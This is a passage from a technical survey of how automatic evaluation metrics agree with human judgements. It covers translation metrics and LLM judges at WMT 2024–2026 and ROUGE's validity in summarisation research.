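| B ahead by a hair | A clearly better | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.47 |
| A clearly better | B clearly better | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.03 |

The second and third pairs are almost the same, but plain accuracy gives one full credit and the other none, while SPA gives each about half credit.

A metric without useful information gets an SPA of about 0.5, and sentinel-src got 0.509 in 2025. SPA's useful range is therefore much narrower than its 0-to-1 scale suggests. SPA is also slightly unfair to lexical metrics, because its permutation test averages segment scores, whereas BLEU and chrF normally add up their counts over the whole test set. The BLEU it tests is therefore slightly different from the one researchers report.

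### Segment accuracy with tie calibration

Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) matches the usual comparison of decoders by their average scores. WMT's segment-level measure is closer to MBR decoding and QE reranking, which use a metric to choose among several translations of one sentence. Freitag and colleagues give these uses as a reason for measuring segment-level agreement. The measure compares only translations of the same source segment, because a metric could otherwise do well just by detecting which segments are hard to translate.

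Ties are a problem here. Raters often give two translations the same score, while COMET, which computes many decimal places, almost never does. Tie calibration therefore treats two metric scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold. For each metric and test set, the organisers use the threshold that gives the highest accuracy:

$$\text{acc}^*_{eq} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} + \text{pairs tied in both}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

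Suppose raters score three translations of a sentence 90, 90 and 70, and COMET scores them 0.861, 0.858 and 0.842. Without a threshold for ties, COMET agrees with the raters on only two of the three pairs, because it separates the two translations that the raters scored equally. If COMET differences below a threshold of 0.005 count as ties, it agrees on all three pairs. With a threshold of 0.02, every pair becomes a tie, and it agrees on only one.

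The share of translation pairs that raters tied has a large effect on a metric's accuracy. Sentinel-src doesn't use the translations, so it ties every pair and its accuracy equals that share. In 2024 it scored 0.680 for English–Spanish, where most translations had few errors or none, and all 26 metrics scored between 0.680 and 0.689. For English–German, sentinel-src scored 0.429, chrF 0.431 and COMET-22 0.482, so by this measure chrF was hardly more useful than sentinel-src for choosing between two German translations of a segment.

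### How learned metrics overtook BLEU

In *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues compared metrics against human judgements of several thousand systems and introduced plain pairwise accuracy. They recommended COMET over BLEU and argued that relying on BLEU alone had led to bad decisions about which systems to deploy. WMT adopted pairwise accuracy the same year.

Later WMT evaluations supported the same conclusion, and the title of the 2022 results paper included the words "stop using BLEU". That year's ranking averaged 201 comparisons, which differed in language pair, type of text and statistic. The organisers reduced the number to 10 in 2023. In 2024 they kept only SPA and segment accuracy for three language pairs, and dropped Pearson's correlation because people mostly use metrics to rank systems or translations.

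In the 2024 results, BLEU came 23rd of 26 metrics and chrF 20th. These are the SPA values that Freitag and colleagues report for four of the metrics:

| Language pair | COMET-22 | chrF | BLEU | GEMBA-ESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.879 | 0.750 | 0.736 | 0.793 |
| English–Spanish | 0.778 | 0.581 | 0.512 | 0.838 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.813 | 0.767 | 0.740 | 0.908 |

COMET-22 beat both lexical metrics on every language pair, although newer learned metrics such as xCOMET ranked above it overall. GEMBA-ESA is an LLM judge that lists a translation's errors before scoring it. It beat COMET-22 on English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese, which were new to the metrics evaluation, but lost to it on English–German, for which WMT had collected ratings for years. The organisers suggest that the lack of training data for the new pairs may have disadvantaged all learned metrics.

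### WMT25

The 2025 evaluation was much broader, covering 16 language pairs, many of them new. References were available for 14 of the 16 pairs. The organisers selected hard passages from news, short stories, video transcripts and social media, using a model that estimates difficulty from the source text. They kept the passages long, so a "segment" was often a whole paragraph. Twelve general language models served as judges, with a prompt similar to the instructions for ESA raters but no reference or examples.

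Lavie and colleagues report these averages over the 14 language pairs with references:

| Metric | Type | SPA | Segment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | LLM judge | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| chrF | lexical | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | lexical | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | learned | 0.711 | 0.530 |
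| COMET-22 | learned | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi | learned, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | reads only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

COMET-22 agreed less with human raters than chrF and even BLEU did at both levels. Its age alone can't explain this, because MetricX-25, a new metric trained on ratings up to 2023, did no better. COMETKiwi did worse than sentinel-cand, which doesn't use the source text, and was barely better at ranking systems than a metric that doesn't use the translations at all.

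Another entry, UvA-MT, is relevant to decoding because it scored each translation by the average probability that a language model, Gemma 3, gave its tokens. Its developers had first adjusted the model so that its probabilities would reflect translation quality. Even after this adjustment, a higher probability did not indicate a better system: UvA-MT's SPA was 0.466, below that of sentinel-src.

The LLM judges' results differ between the two levels, probably because of ties. Claude 4, for example, had one of the highest SPA values but one of the lowest segment accuracies. Raters tied about 19 percent of pairs, judging by sentinel-src, so a metric that never tied and ordered translations at random would get about 0.40. Claude 4 got 0.352, although its scores clearly carried useful information about quality. If a judge gives many translations the same round number, such as 85, calibration cannot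 undo the resulting ties, because a threshold can only add more. These ties matter less for a system's average, where small differences on many segments add up.

Other ways of using language models worked better on segments. GEMBA-v2, which runs on a smaller version of GPT-4.1, scored 0.533. TASER, based on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, scored 0.499 without a reference and 0.549 with one, close to chrF. Small models were poor at evaluating systems, with an SPA of 0.527 for Mistral 7B and 0.576 for AyaExpanse 8B, so the high figures apply only to large models.

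### Possible explanations for the reversal

The organisers found the success of the lexical metrics surprising and suggested several possible reasons: the texts were hard, the segments were long, each language pair had fewer segments, and the languages and translation quality varied more than before. They did not test these explanations separately.

The use of soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) does not seem to have caused COMET-22's decline. With plain pairwise accuracy, COMET-22 scored 0.701, chrF 0.783 and GPT-4.1 0.849, almost the same as with SPA. SPA's main advantage was separating the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups instead of 10. Translation systems tuned towards metrics explain part of COMET-22's decline, but chrF is still slightly ahead when they are excluded, at 0.786 to 0.770.

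Length is a plausible cause, because a single error changes COMET-22's averaged vectors less in a paragraph than in a short sentence. But splitting paragraphs did not solve the problem for a related metric. The entry SEGALE-QE divided the texts into sentences, aligned them with the source and scored each with a version of MetricX. Its SPA was 0.654, while MetricX-25 applied to whole segments without a reference had an SPA of 0.681.

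The variety of languages fits the evidence better. In 2024, GEMBA-ESA had already outperformed COMET-22 only on the two language pairs that lacked training ratings, and in 2025 there were many more such pairs. This explanation would also account for MetricX-25's weak result. If it is right, COMET-22's average of 0.709 understates its reliability for English–German, which many decoding studies use.

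### Poor references

In 2025, raters also scored the reference translations, without assuming they were correct. In five language pairs, including English–Estonian and English–Icelandic, the reference was better than every machine translation. In three others it was mediocre. The English–Chinese reference ranked between 11th and 13th of 19 entries, and the English–Russian and Czech–German references did only slightly better.

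Lavie and colleagues compared each metric's average SPA on these two groups. It fell by 0.152 for chrF and 0.151 for BLEU between the good references and the poor ones, but by only 0.043 for COMET-22. chrF's lead over COMET-22 was therefore about 0.11 smaller where references were poor, and its average lead over all 14 pairs was only 0.08. A lexical metric depends entirely on the reference's wording, so a clumsy reference makes it penalise better translations, whereas COMET-22 also uses the source.

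The two groups differ in more than the quality of their references, so the losses of the lexical metrics are only a rough estimate of the effect of poor references. Several small LLM judges did much better on the group with poor references, with gains of up to 0.20. These judges don't use references, so the gains probably come from the languages, because Russian, Chinese and German are far better represented in the training data of language models than Estonian or Icelandic.

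### Catastrophic translations

The 2025 output also contained many complete failures. Some systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in Latin script instead of Cyrillic. The automatic metrics that the organisers used to choose systems for human rating had not revealed any major problem.

Lavie and colleagues defined a translation as catastrophic if its ESA score was below 10 out of 100. For each metric they found the score threshold that best separated these translations from the rest, and computed the F1 (in percent):

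| Rater or metric | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rating | 98 | 78 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| COMETKiwi | 84 | 58 | 55 |
| COMET-22 | 79 | 30 | 42 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 |
| Sentinel-src | 76 | 18 | 8 |

The Arabic scores are high largely because so many of the translations were catastrophic. Labelling every one of them catastrophic would score about 76, and COMET-22 scored only three points higher. For Serbian, COMET-22 found far more of the catastrophic translations than chrF did, but far fewer than the large LLM judges or a second human rater. COMETKiwi beat COMET-22 on all three languages despite being much worse at ranking systems, so a metric's SPA is a poor guide to how well it catches rare catastrophic translations.

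For English into Estonian, Icelandic and Russian, even the second human rating scored only 24, 46 and 13. No metric can do well on this test when people disagree this much about which translations are catastrophic. COMET-22 scored close to the second human rating on Icelandic and Russian.

### WMT26

The 2026 evaluation changed the ratings, the references and the segment-level measure. Raters used contrastive ESA, in which they see three translations of the same text at once. According to the task description (WMT, 2026), any references would be machine translations that people had corrected or translations that a program had selected, whereas in earlier years professionals had translated from scratch. In its overview, WMT (2026) lists 21 language pairs and asks participants who can't cover them all to prioritise eight, such as Czech–German and English–Northern Sámi.

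In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch propose a new segment-level measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). It takes the difference between the scores of two translations of the same segment and computes Pearson's correlation between the human and metric differences over all segments. A pair that raters scored 95 and 40 has much more influence than a pair they scored 80 and 78.

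Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues published the results in October 2026 in *Findings of the WMT26 Shared Task on Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Systems*. A technical report on Tencent's translation models, *Hy-MT3* (2026), reproduces their figures for the eight priority pairs:

| Metric | Type | SPA | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
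| chrF | lexical | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | learned | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | learned | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| COMETKiwi | learned, no reference | 0.724 | 0.426 |

Tencent's own judge, TransRubric, which checks a translation against a list of criteria, had an SPA of 0.920 and a PDP of 0.744 on the same data. It used Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the criteria added little to what a simpler prompt achieved with that model.

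COMET-22 was again behind chrF at system level, by 0.028, but slightly ahead at segment level. The larger xCOMET-XXL was worse than COMET-22 on both measures, although xCOMET had been well ahead in 2024. The LLM judges now led at segment level too, by a wide margin. Newer models and the change from segment accuracy to PDP are both possible reasons. If raters score two translations 80 and 78 and a judge gives both 80, the judge fails that pair under segment accuracy but loses almost nothing under PDP.

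The new kind of reference could also affect lexical metrics such as chrF. A corrected machine translation keeps much of the original system's wording, so chrF scores may be biased towards that system and others that translate like it. If the reference were corrected beam search output, a comparison of decoders could be biased towards beam search in the same way.

### Why SPA values from different years are not comparable

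COMET-22 is the same model every year, but its average SPA has gone down and then up again:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.823 | 0.709 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.699 | 0.789 | 0.890 |
| Language pairs in the average | 3 | 14 | 8 |
| Human ratings | MQM | ESA, MQM for two pairs | contrastive ESA |
| References | translated from scratch | translated from scratch | corrected or selected machine output |

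Since the metric did not change, the change in its agreement with human raters must come from the test, partly from which systems were compared. Suppose a metric gets an SPA of 0.98 on pairs of systems that are far apart in quality and 0.60 on pairs that are close. If 80 percent of pairs are far apart, its overall SPA is about 0.90. If only 40 percent are, it is about 0.75. Two decoders on the same model usually resemble a close pair, so even the high SPA values of 2026 may overstate how well the metric agrees with human raters when comparing decoders.

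Measured agreement also depends on the human ratings. More careful ratings, or more of them, make people's preferences more certain, which changes the human p-values that SPA compares the metric against. Popov and colleagues found that different protocols can rank the same systems differently. They attribute this partly to MQM and ESA emphasising accuracy of meaning, on which machine translations in their study now surpass the human reference. A metric that rewards good style would therefore get less credit under these protocols than under one that gave style equal weight.

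Comparisons within a year are safer than comparisons across years, because all metrics are tested on the same systems, texts and ratings. COMET-22 was ahead of chrF by 0.12 in 2024 and behind it by 0.08 in 2025 and 0.03 in 2026. The segment-level figures for 2025 and 2026 cannot be compared with each other, because 0.539 is an accuracy and 0.610 is a correlation.

### COMET or an LLM judge?

The main argument for LLM judges is their agreement with human raters. In both 2025 and 2026, the best of them ranked translation systems better than COMET-22 did, without using a reference translation. They were also much better at detecting text in the wrong script.

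Tencent's team compared TransRubric with ten professional annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. English translation experts revised the annotators' scores, and the team used the average of the revised scores as the standard. TransRubric agreed with that standard on 59.9 percent of pairs. This was better than seven of the ten annotators, whose average was 54.7 percent, even though the standard came from their own scores.

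*Hy-MT3* presents the judge as far more consistent than people. When the judge scored the same translation ten times, the standard deviation averaged 3.3 points out of 100, compared with 15.6 across the ten annotators. But this compares repeated scores from one judge with scores from ten different people, some of whom are stricter than others. COMET-22 has practically no random variation, because the same model gives the same text the same score. The judge's random variation hardly matters for averages, since averaging over 1,000 segments reduces it to about 0.1 points. It matters more when a decoder chooses between two translations of one sentence.

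Cost is a more serious objection. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) designed an LLM judge to be cheap. It runs GPT-5.4 without reasoning, takes up to 20 segments per request and returns a score with no list of errors. Scoring the WMT26 test data still took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens. A study of decoders may need to score the same test set under dozens of settings, and each setting adds to the cost. COMET-22 is small enough to run on a single graphics card at little cost.

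Commercial judges also change. WMT's organisers used GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 in 2025, and planned to use GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash as baselines a year later. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody can use it to score a new decoder and compare the result with older scores. COMET-22's parameters are public and fixed, so a researcher can still reproduce a score from 2022 or add a decoder to an old comparison. This is a good reason to keep reporting COMET, although reproducing a score also reproduces any bias in it.

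Judges with downloadable weights avoid the problem of withdrawn models, as long as researchers publish the exact model, prompt and settings. In 2025 the best of them at ranking systems was Cohere's Command A, with an SPA of 0.812, compared with 0.789 for chrF and 0.849 for GPT-4.1. The subtitle of the WMT26 findings paper describes compact open models as "competitive quality evaluators". Like WMT's other findings, this applies to comparisons between different translation systems, not between decoders on one model.

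## Agreement between ROUGE and human raters in summarisation

In its first tests, on summaries from the early 2000s, ROUGE agreed well with human raters. Later studies of neural summarisers found much weaker agreement, especially between systems with similar scores. A new system typically scores about half a point higher than its predecessor on the usual 0-to-100 scale. For systems that close, the best available estimates put ROUGE's correlation with human raters near zero.

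### The first validation

Lin tested ROUGE on summaries from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC) of 2001 to 2003. *Looking for a Few Good Metrics* (Lin, 2004) gives Pearson correlations between the systems' average ROUGE scores and their average human scores. These are some of the figures for 100-word summaries:

| Summaries of | References | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
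| Single articles, 2001 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Single articles, 2001 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Single articles, 2002 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sets of articles, 2003 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Sets of articles, 2003 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

Lin suggested that the results for sets of articles were weaker because there were only about 30 sets, compared with over 100 single articles. In an experiment that varied the sample size, ROUGE-1's average correlation rose from 0.02 on one article to 0.70 on 51. Using three references instead of one raised the correlation on 51 articles only to 0.72. Removing common words such as "the" before counting also raised ROUGE-1's correlation, from 0.48 to 0.86 on the 2001 sets of articles.

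The human scores in these tests measured much the same thing as ROUGE. An assessor took each unit of one reference (a sentence or part of one) and estimated how much of its content the candidate conveyed. The candidate's coverage score was the average over all units. A candidate could get high coverage despite clumsy sentences or invented facts, so a high correlation with coverage is little evidence that ROUGE reflects these faults.

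DUC's systems also differed from current ones. According to a paper abstract from that period on LORIA's *UE 903 NLG*, a university course page, the most successful methods for summarising sets of articles were still largely extractive: they copied sentences from the source. The abstract also reports an experiment in which a program chose sentences using the word frequencies of the human summaries. On average, its extracts scored higher on ROUGE than the human summaries did.

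*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński et al., 2020) adds that the older systems wrote worse summaries than modern ones. It cites Peyrard (2019), who found that common metrics agreed with one another on summaries of the quality older systems produced but differed widely on better ones. Metrics that contradict each other can't all agree with human raters, and the DUC data can't show which ones do.

### Three studies of neural summarisers

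Between 2019 and 2020, three groups compared ROUGE with new human ratings of summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. In the first study, *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues had five judges rate each of 13 systems' summaries of 100 articles for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. With one reference summary per article, Pearson's correlation between ROUGE and the ratings was between 0.03 and 0.08 for every quality and every version of ROUGE. When they compared system rankings instead of scores, Kendall's correlation was about 0.3. It was higher for the three extractive systems, at 0.42 to 0.49, than for the ten abstractive ones, which write their own sentences.

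On the full test set, these 13 systems all had ROUGE-1 scores between 39.5 and 41.6, and five scored lower than a program that copied the first three sentences of each article. With differences this small, high agreement between ROUGE and human raters would have been surprising. The researchers also checked 200 abstractive summaries for factual errors, which ROUGE was not designed to measure, and found them in 60.

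Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, covered a wider range of quality. They had annotators mark the errors in ten systems' summaries of 150 articles, using a protocol adapted from MQM. Errors have the same weights as in xCOMET (1, 5 or 10 points), and the score is

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{total error points}}{\text{number of words}}\right)$$

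A 50-word summary with one major error therefore scores 90. At the system level, Pearson's correlation with these scores was 0.78 for ROUGE-1, 0.73 for ROUGE-2 and 0.52 for ROUGE-L. On single summaries, the correlations were 0.40, 0.32 and 0.32.

The system-level correlation between ROUGE-1 and human scores depends heavily on one system. An early neural summariser had a human score of 37, while all the others scored between 68 and 89, and it also had the lowest ROUGE-1 score. Removing it lowers the correlation from 0.78 across ten systems to 0.46 across nine. The neural summariser's ROUGE-L score was three points higher than that of TextRank, an older program that copies sentences from the source text, although TextRank's human score was twice as high.

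ROUGE was also misleading for Bottom-Up, which first selects material from the article and then writes a summary from it. Its ROUGE-1 was 41.2, almost the same as the 41.1 of SummaRuNNer, which copies whole sentences. But Bottom-Up's human score was 68, compared with 85 for SummaRuNNer. Bottom-Up chose much of the right content, which raises ROUGE, but its summaries misrepresented something in the source 68 times, while SummaRuNNer's never did.

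SummEval, the third study, has since become a standard test for summarisation metrics. It contains ratings of 16 systems on 100 articles, with 11 references per article. Three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities as in the 2019 study, according to *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), which reuses the data. Fabbri and colleagues report these system-level Kendall correlations with the experts:

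| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

A correlation of 0.41 means that ROUGE-1 scores put about 70 percent of system pairs in the same order as the experts' relevance ratings. For coherence, the figure for ROUGE-L was about 54 percent, barely better than chance.

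ROUGE agreed better with human raters on consistency than on relevance, even though it doesn't use the source article. The last row of the table measures the length of the passages a system copies from the article. This measure uses no reference, yet it predicted consistency better than any version of ROUGE in the table. Copied text is usually true to the article, and it may also share more words with the references. ROUGE's agreement with raters on consistency could therefore come largely from differences in how much the systems copied. If so, it would not carry over to systems that all write their own sentences.

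The quality of the ratings also affects these correlations. Fabbri and colleagues had crowd workers rate the same summaries as the experts. One summary claimed that an incident "was caught on a manhole cover", and the experts gave it 2.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.4. Another, which contained "camera camera camera", got 1.7 for fluency from experts and 2.8 from crowd workers. The 2019 study had sought the judgement of average English speakers, and such lenient ratings may partly explain its low correlations.

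### Systems with similar scores

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argued in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* that all these studies tested ROUGE on an easier task than the one researchers use it for. They proposed two changes to how the correlation is calculated and applied them to SummEval and REALSumm, a similar collection with 25 systems. REALSumm's human scores come from a checklist of content units.

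The first change concerns which summaries count. Human raters had judged only 100 summaries per system, and earlier studies computed the average ROUGE score on the same 100. But researchers who compare systems use the whole CNN/DailyMail test set of 11,490 articles. Deutsch and colleagues therefore averaged ROUGE over the whole set. If $x_i^j$ and $z_i^j$ are the ROUGE and human scores of system $i$ on article $j$, the correlation over $N$ systems is

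$$r_{\text{sys}} = \tau\left(\left\{\left(\frac{1}{M_{\text{test}}}\sum_{j=1}^{M_{\text{test}}} x_i^j,\;\; \frac{1}{M_{\text{jud}}}\sum_{j=1}^{M_{\text{jud}}} z_i^j\right)\right\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

where $M_{\text{test}}$ is 11,490, $M_{\text{jud}}$ is 100 and $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation. This removed about 99 percent of the variance in the average metric scores and made the estimated correlations more precise. Confidence intervals became 51 percent narrower on SummEval and 16 percent narrower on REALSumm. They had been very wide before. For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, the 95 percent interval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the differences between versions of ROUGE in the table above could easily be due to chance.

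The second change concerns which pairs of systems count. Kendall's correlation normally includes every pair, even one in which a system is far better than the other. To find out what gaps researchers actually report, Deutsch and colleagues surveyed 23 papers from 2020 and 2021. The two best systems in each paper differed by 0.49 ROUGE-1 points on average, with a range from 0.12 to 1.28. The new measure, which they write as $r_{\text{sys}}\Delta(\ell, u)$, includes only pairs whose metric scores differ by at least $\ell$ and at most $u$. With $\ell = 0$ and $u = 0.5$, it tests ROUGE-1 on gaps of the usual size:

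| Pairs of systems | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| At most 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart | 0.08 | 0.00 |

SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, of which about 24 are within half a point. A correlation of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 ordered about 13 of these as the raters did and 11 in the opposite order. The correlation on the remaining pairs works out at about 0.54, so these easier pairs account for nearly all of the overall 0.45. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L gave similar results. BERTScore's correlation also fell on the closest fifth of SummEval pairs, from 0.77 to 0.42.

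A simple model shows why this happens. Suppose a system's wording habits can shift its ROUGE-1 by up to one point in either direction, whatever the quality of its summaries. These shifts cannot reverse the order of two systems when the difference in quality is worth five points, but they easily can when it is worth half a point. A larger test set would not remove this bias. With all 11,490 articles, the ranking of systems by ROUGE hardly changes between random samples, so a half-point lead can be highly repeatable without showing that the summaries are better.

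The results of Huang and colleagues fit this pattern. In eight pairs of their ten systems, the two systems score less than one ROUGE-1 point apart, and ROUGE-1 ranks only four of these pairs in the same order as the annotators did. It matches the annotators' order in 33 of the other 37 pairs.

The main objection to the near-zero figures is that the human ratings may be too noisy to test close pairs of systems. Deutsch and colleagues estimated that human rankings from two random samples of 100 articles would have a Kendall correlation of at most 0.80 to 0.85, which means that 8 to 10 percent of pairs would change order. If raters cannot reliably order two systems, even a perfect metric will often contradict them. The researchers acknowledge this problem and note that very few pairs were available. Their results therefore don't establish how well ROUGE orders close systems, but they do show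 that the earlier high correlations are not evidence that it can, since those came from pairs that were far apart. The researchers recommend having people directly compare summaries from similar systems to settle the question.

They also partly defend ROUGE. Because its correlation over all pairs is clearly positive, they expect a long series of small gains to lead to better summaries on average, even if some of the gains are not real. This gives some support for using ROUGE to track the field's progress over years, but less for using it to choose between two decoders that differ by half a point.

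### Summaries written by language models

Most of the neural systems in these studies had learned to summarise from thousands of articles with reference summaries. A general language model can summarise from a plain instruction, and its summaries need not resemble any reference collection. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared both kinds of system on 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022, which were too recent to be in the standard test sets.

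GPT-3 was asked for three-sentence summaries of the CNN articles and one-sentence summaries of the BBC articles. Three people per article compared its summaries with those from BRIO, which had the best ROUGE scores among the trained summarisers of the time, and T0, another model that follows instructions. They picked the best and worst according to what they would want to see when browsing the web. They overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's summaries, although these scored about 7 ROUGE-L points lower on average than those of the best trained systems.

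An article about mortgage rates shows how ROUGE and human raters can disagree. BRIO and T0 kept the exact rate of 5.09 percent and the article's phrase about rising prices pushing buyers "to the sidelines". GPT-3 left out the figure and described rates that had dipped but were well above the previous year's, struggling buyers, and likely further increases. CNN/DailyMail references contain many names and numbers and copy much of their wording from the articles, and BRIO had learned to write that way. GPT-3's summaries had fewer names and figures but covered more of the article. Their sentences were also longer, which may have influenced the raters.

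In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) suspected that poor references had distorted such comparisons. They hired freelance writers to produce better summaries, and raters judged the best language models' summaries to be about as good, even though the writers paraphrased more.

*References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares four language models from 2024 on 48 documents from 12 genres, such as interviews and travel guides. Each document also had five human summaries. Three graduate students in computational linguistics rated all nine summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them, and picked the best and the worst. A random pick would select any given summary about 11 percent of the time.

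| Writer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Consistency | Relevance | Picked as best | Picked as worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 45.0 | 34.5 | 4.48 | 4.26 | 17% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 34.2 | 4.61 | 4.07 | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 44.0 | 34.2 | 4.33 | 4.23 | 16% | 12% |
| Llama 3 (3B) | 43.5 | 35.3 | 4.14 | 4.09 | 12% | 20% |
| People (average) | – | – | 4.48 | 4.22 | 9% | 10% |

GPT-4o scored highest on ROUGE-1, by two points, and Llama scored highest on ROUGE-L, by almost one. Raters most often picked Claude's summaries as the best and Llama's as the worst, and Llama also had the lowest score for consistency. Four systems are too few for a meaningful system-level correlation. Across individual summaries, Casola and colleagues also found little or no correlation between the ratings and any metric they tested. The metrics had correlated somewhat better with ratings of SummEval's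 older systems, as one would expect if agreement declines when summaries improve.

### The choice and number of references

People who summarise the same article disagree about what matters. Kryściński and colleagues asked five annotators to summarise each of 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had relied on. The articles had about 17 sentences each, but all five annotators agreed on only about three sentences across all 100 articles. Giving the annotators three questions that the summary had to answer raised the number to about 25. A general-purpose reference summary is therefore one of many possible summaries, and ROUGE penalises a system for producing a different one.

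Casola and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference affects rankings. They drew one of SummEval's 11 references at random for each article, ranked the 16 older systems against the chosen references, and repeated this 100 times. The average Kendall correlation between two such rankings was 0.49 for ROUGE-1 and 0.55 for ROUGE-L, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. A correlation of 0.49 means that about one in four pairs of systems changed order, although the summaries were the same.

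Metrics that give credit for similar meaning were more stable. The correlation was 0.68 for BERTScore and 0.79 for BLEURT. METEOR, an older metric that also matches word stems and synonyms, reached 0.78 with little computation. When each summary was scored against its closest reference, ROUGE needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore with one. These rankings used only 100 articles. On the full test set, much of the random variation would average out, but a style shared by most of the references would still favour the same systems.

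The references in CNN/DailyMail share a style, but it is not very good. They are bullet points from the news websites, joined together. One example in Fabbri and colleagues' paper ends by inviting readers to click for the latest Manchester United news, and the experts gave it 2.0 for consistency and 2.3 for relevance. Kryściński and colleagues found links, placeholder text or similar stray text in about 4 percent of the test set's references. Huang and colleagues were more positive. The 150 references they checked scored 96 out of 100, ahead of all ten systems, but still contained 63 accuracy errors, including details that were not in the article.

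In another test, Casola and colleagues treated the original CNN/DailyMail reference as a system's output and scored it against SummEval's ten additional references, written by crowd workers. On metrics that count shared words, including ROUGE, it scored lower than the systems' summaries in all cases but one. Measured by ROUGE, then, the usual references are worse summaries than the output they are used to judge.

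The evidence on whether more references improve ROUGE's agreement with human raters is mixed. Lin found a small benefit on the DUC data. Kryściński and colleagues found that agreement fell slightly. For example, the Pearson correlation between ROUGE-1 and relevance ratings fell from 0.07 with one reference to 0.05 with ten. Casola and colleagues found a consistent improvement on single summaries in SummEval, but none on the 48 documents of mixed genres.

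The additional references cannot explain why the 2019 results conflict with SummEval's, because both used references from the same collection. The ratings are a more likely reason, since SummEval's came from experts. For the language models' summaries, the references may no longer be better than the candidates. Raters scored the human summaries about the same as the models', so further references provide more examples of acceptable summaries but do not set a higher standard.

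### What a large gap can show

Researchers still use ROUGE widely despite these findings. Casola and colleagues surveyed summarisation papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found ROUGE in 79 percent of them, compared with 44 percent for BERTScore. They attribute the popularity of metrics like ROUGE to their simplicity, low computing requirements, reproducibility and ease of use in other languages. ROUGE is also transparent, since readers can see from the matching words why one summary scored higher than another. However, its scores are reproducible only if researchers use the same program and settings.

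The argument that matters most for comparing systems is that a large gap in ROUGE is informative. Deutsch and colleagues support this, having found nearly perfect correlations with human ratings for the pairs of systems that were furthest apart. Goyal and colleagues describe a common rule of thumb that gaps of five points or more reflect human preferences, but their own results contradict it, because people preferred GPT-3 even though it scored about seven points lower.

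Large differences in ROUGE sometimes conflicted with human ratings even before GPT-3. Huang and colleagues found that Bottom-Up scored 7.4 ROUGE-1 points higher than TextRank, but its human score was 9 points lower. In this comparison and the one between BRIO and GPT-3, the two systems worked in different ways. Bottom-Up wrote new sentences while TextRank copied them, and BRIO had learned from the reference collection while GPT-3 was following an instruction. A large ROUGE gap is better evidence of human preference when both systems had the same training and write in a similar style.

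Two decoders run on the same model meet the first condition. If one scores five ROUGE points lower than the other, the most likely explanation is a real fault, such as repetition or gibberish. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because decoders differ in summary length and in how closely they keep to typical wording, and both affect ROUGE whether or not they improve the summary.

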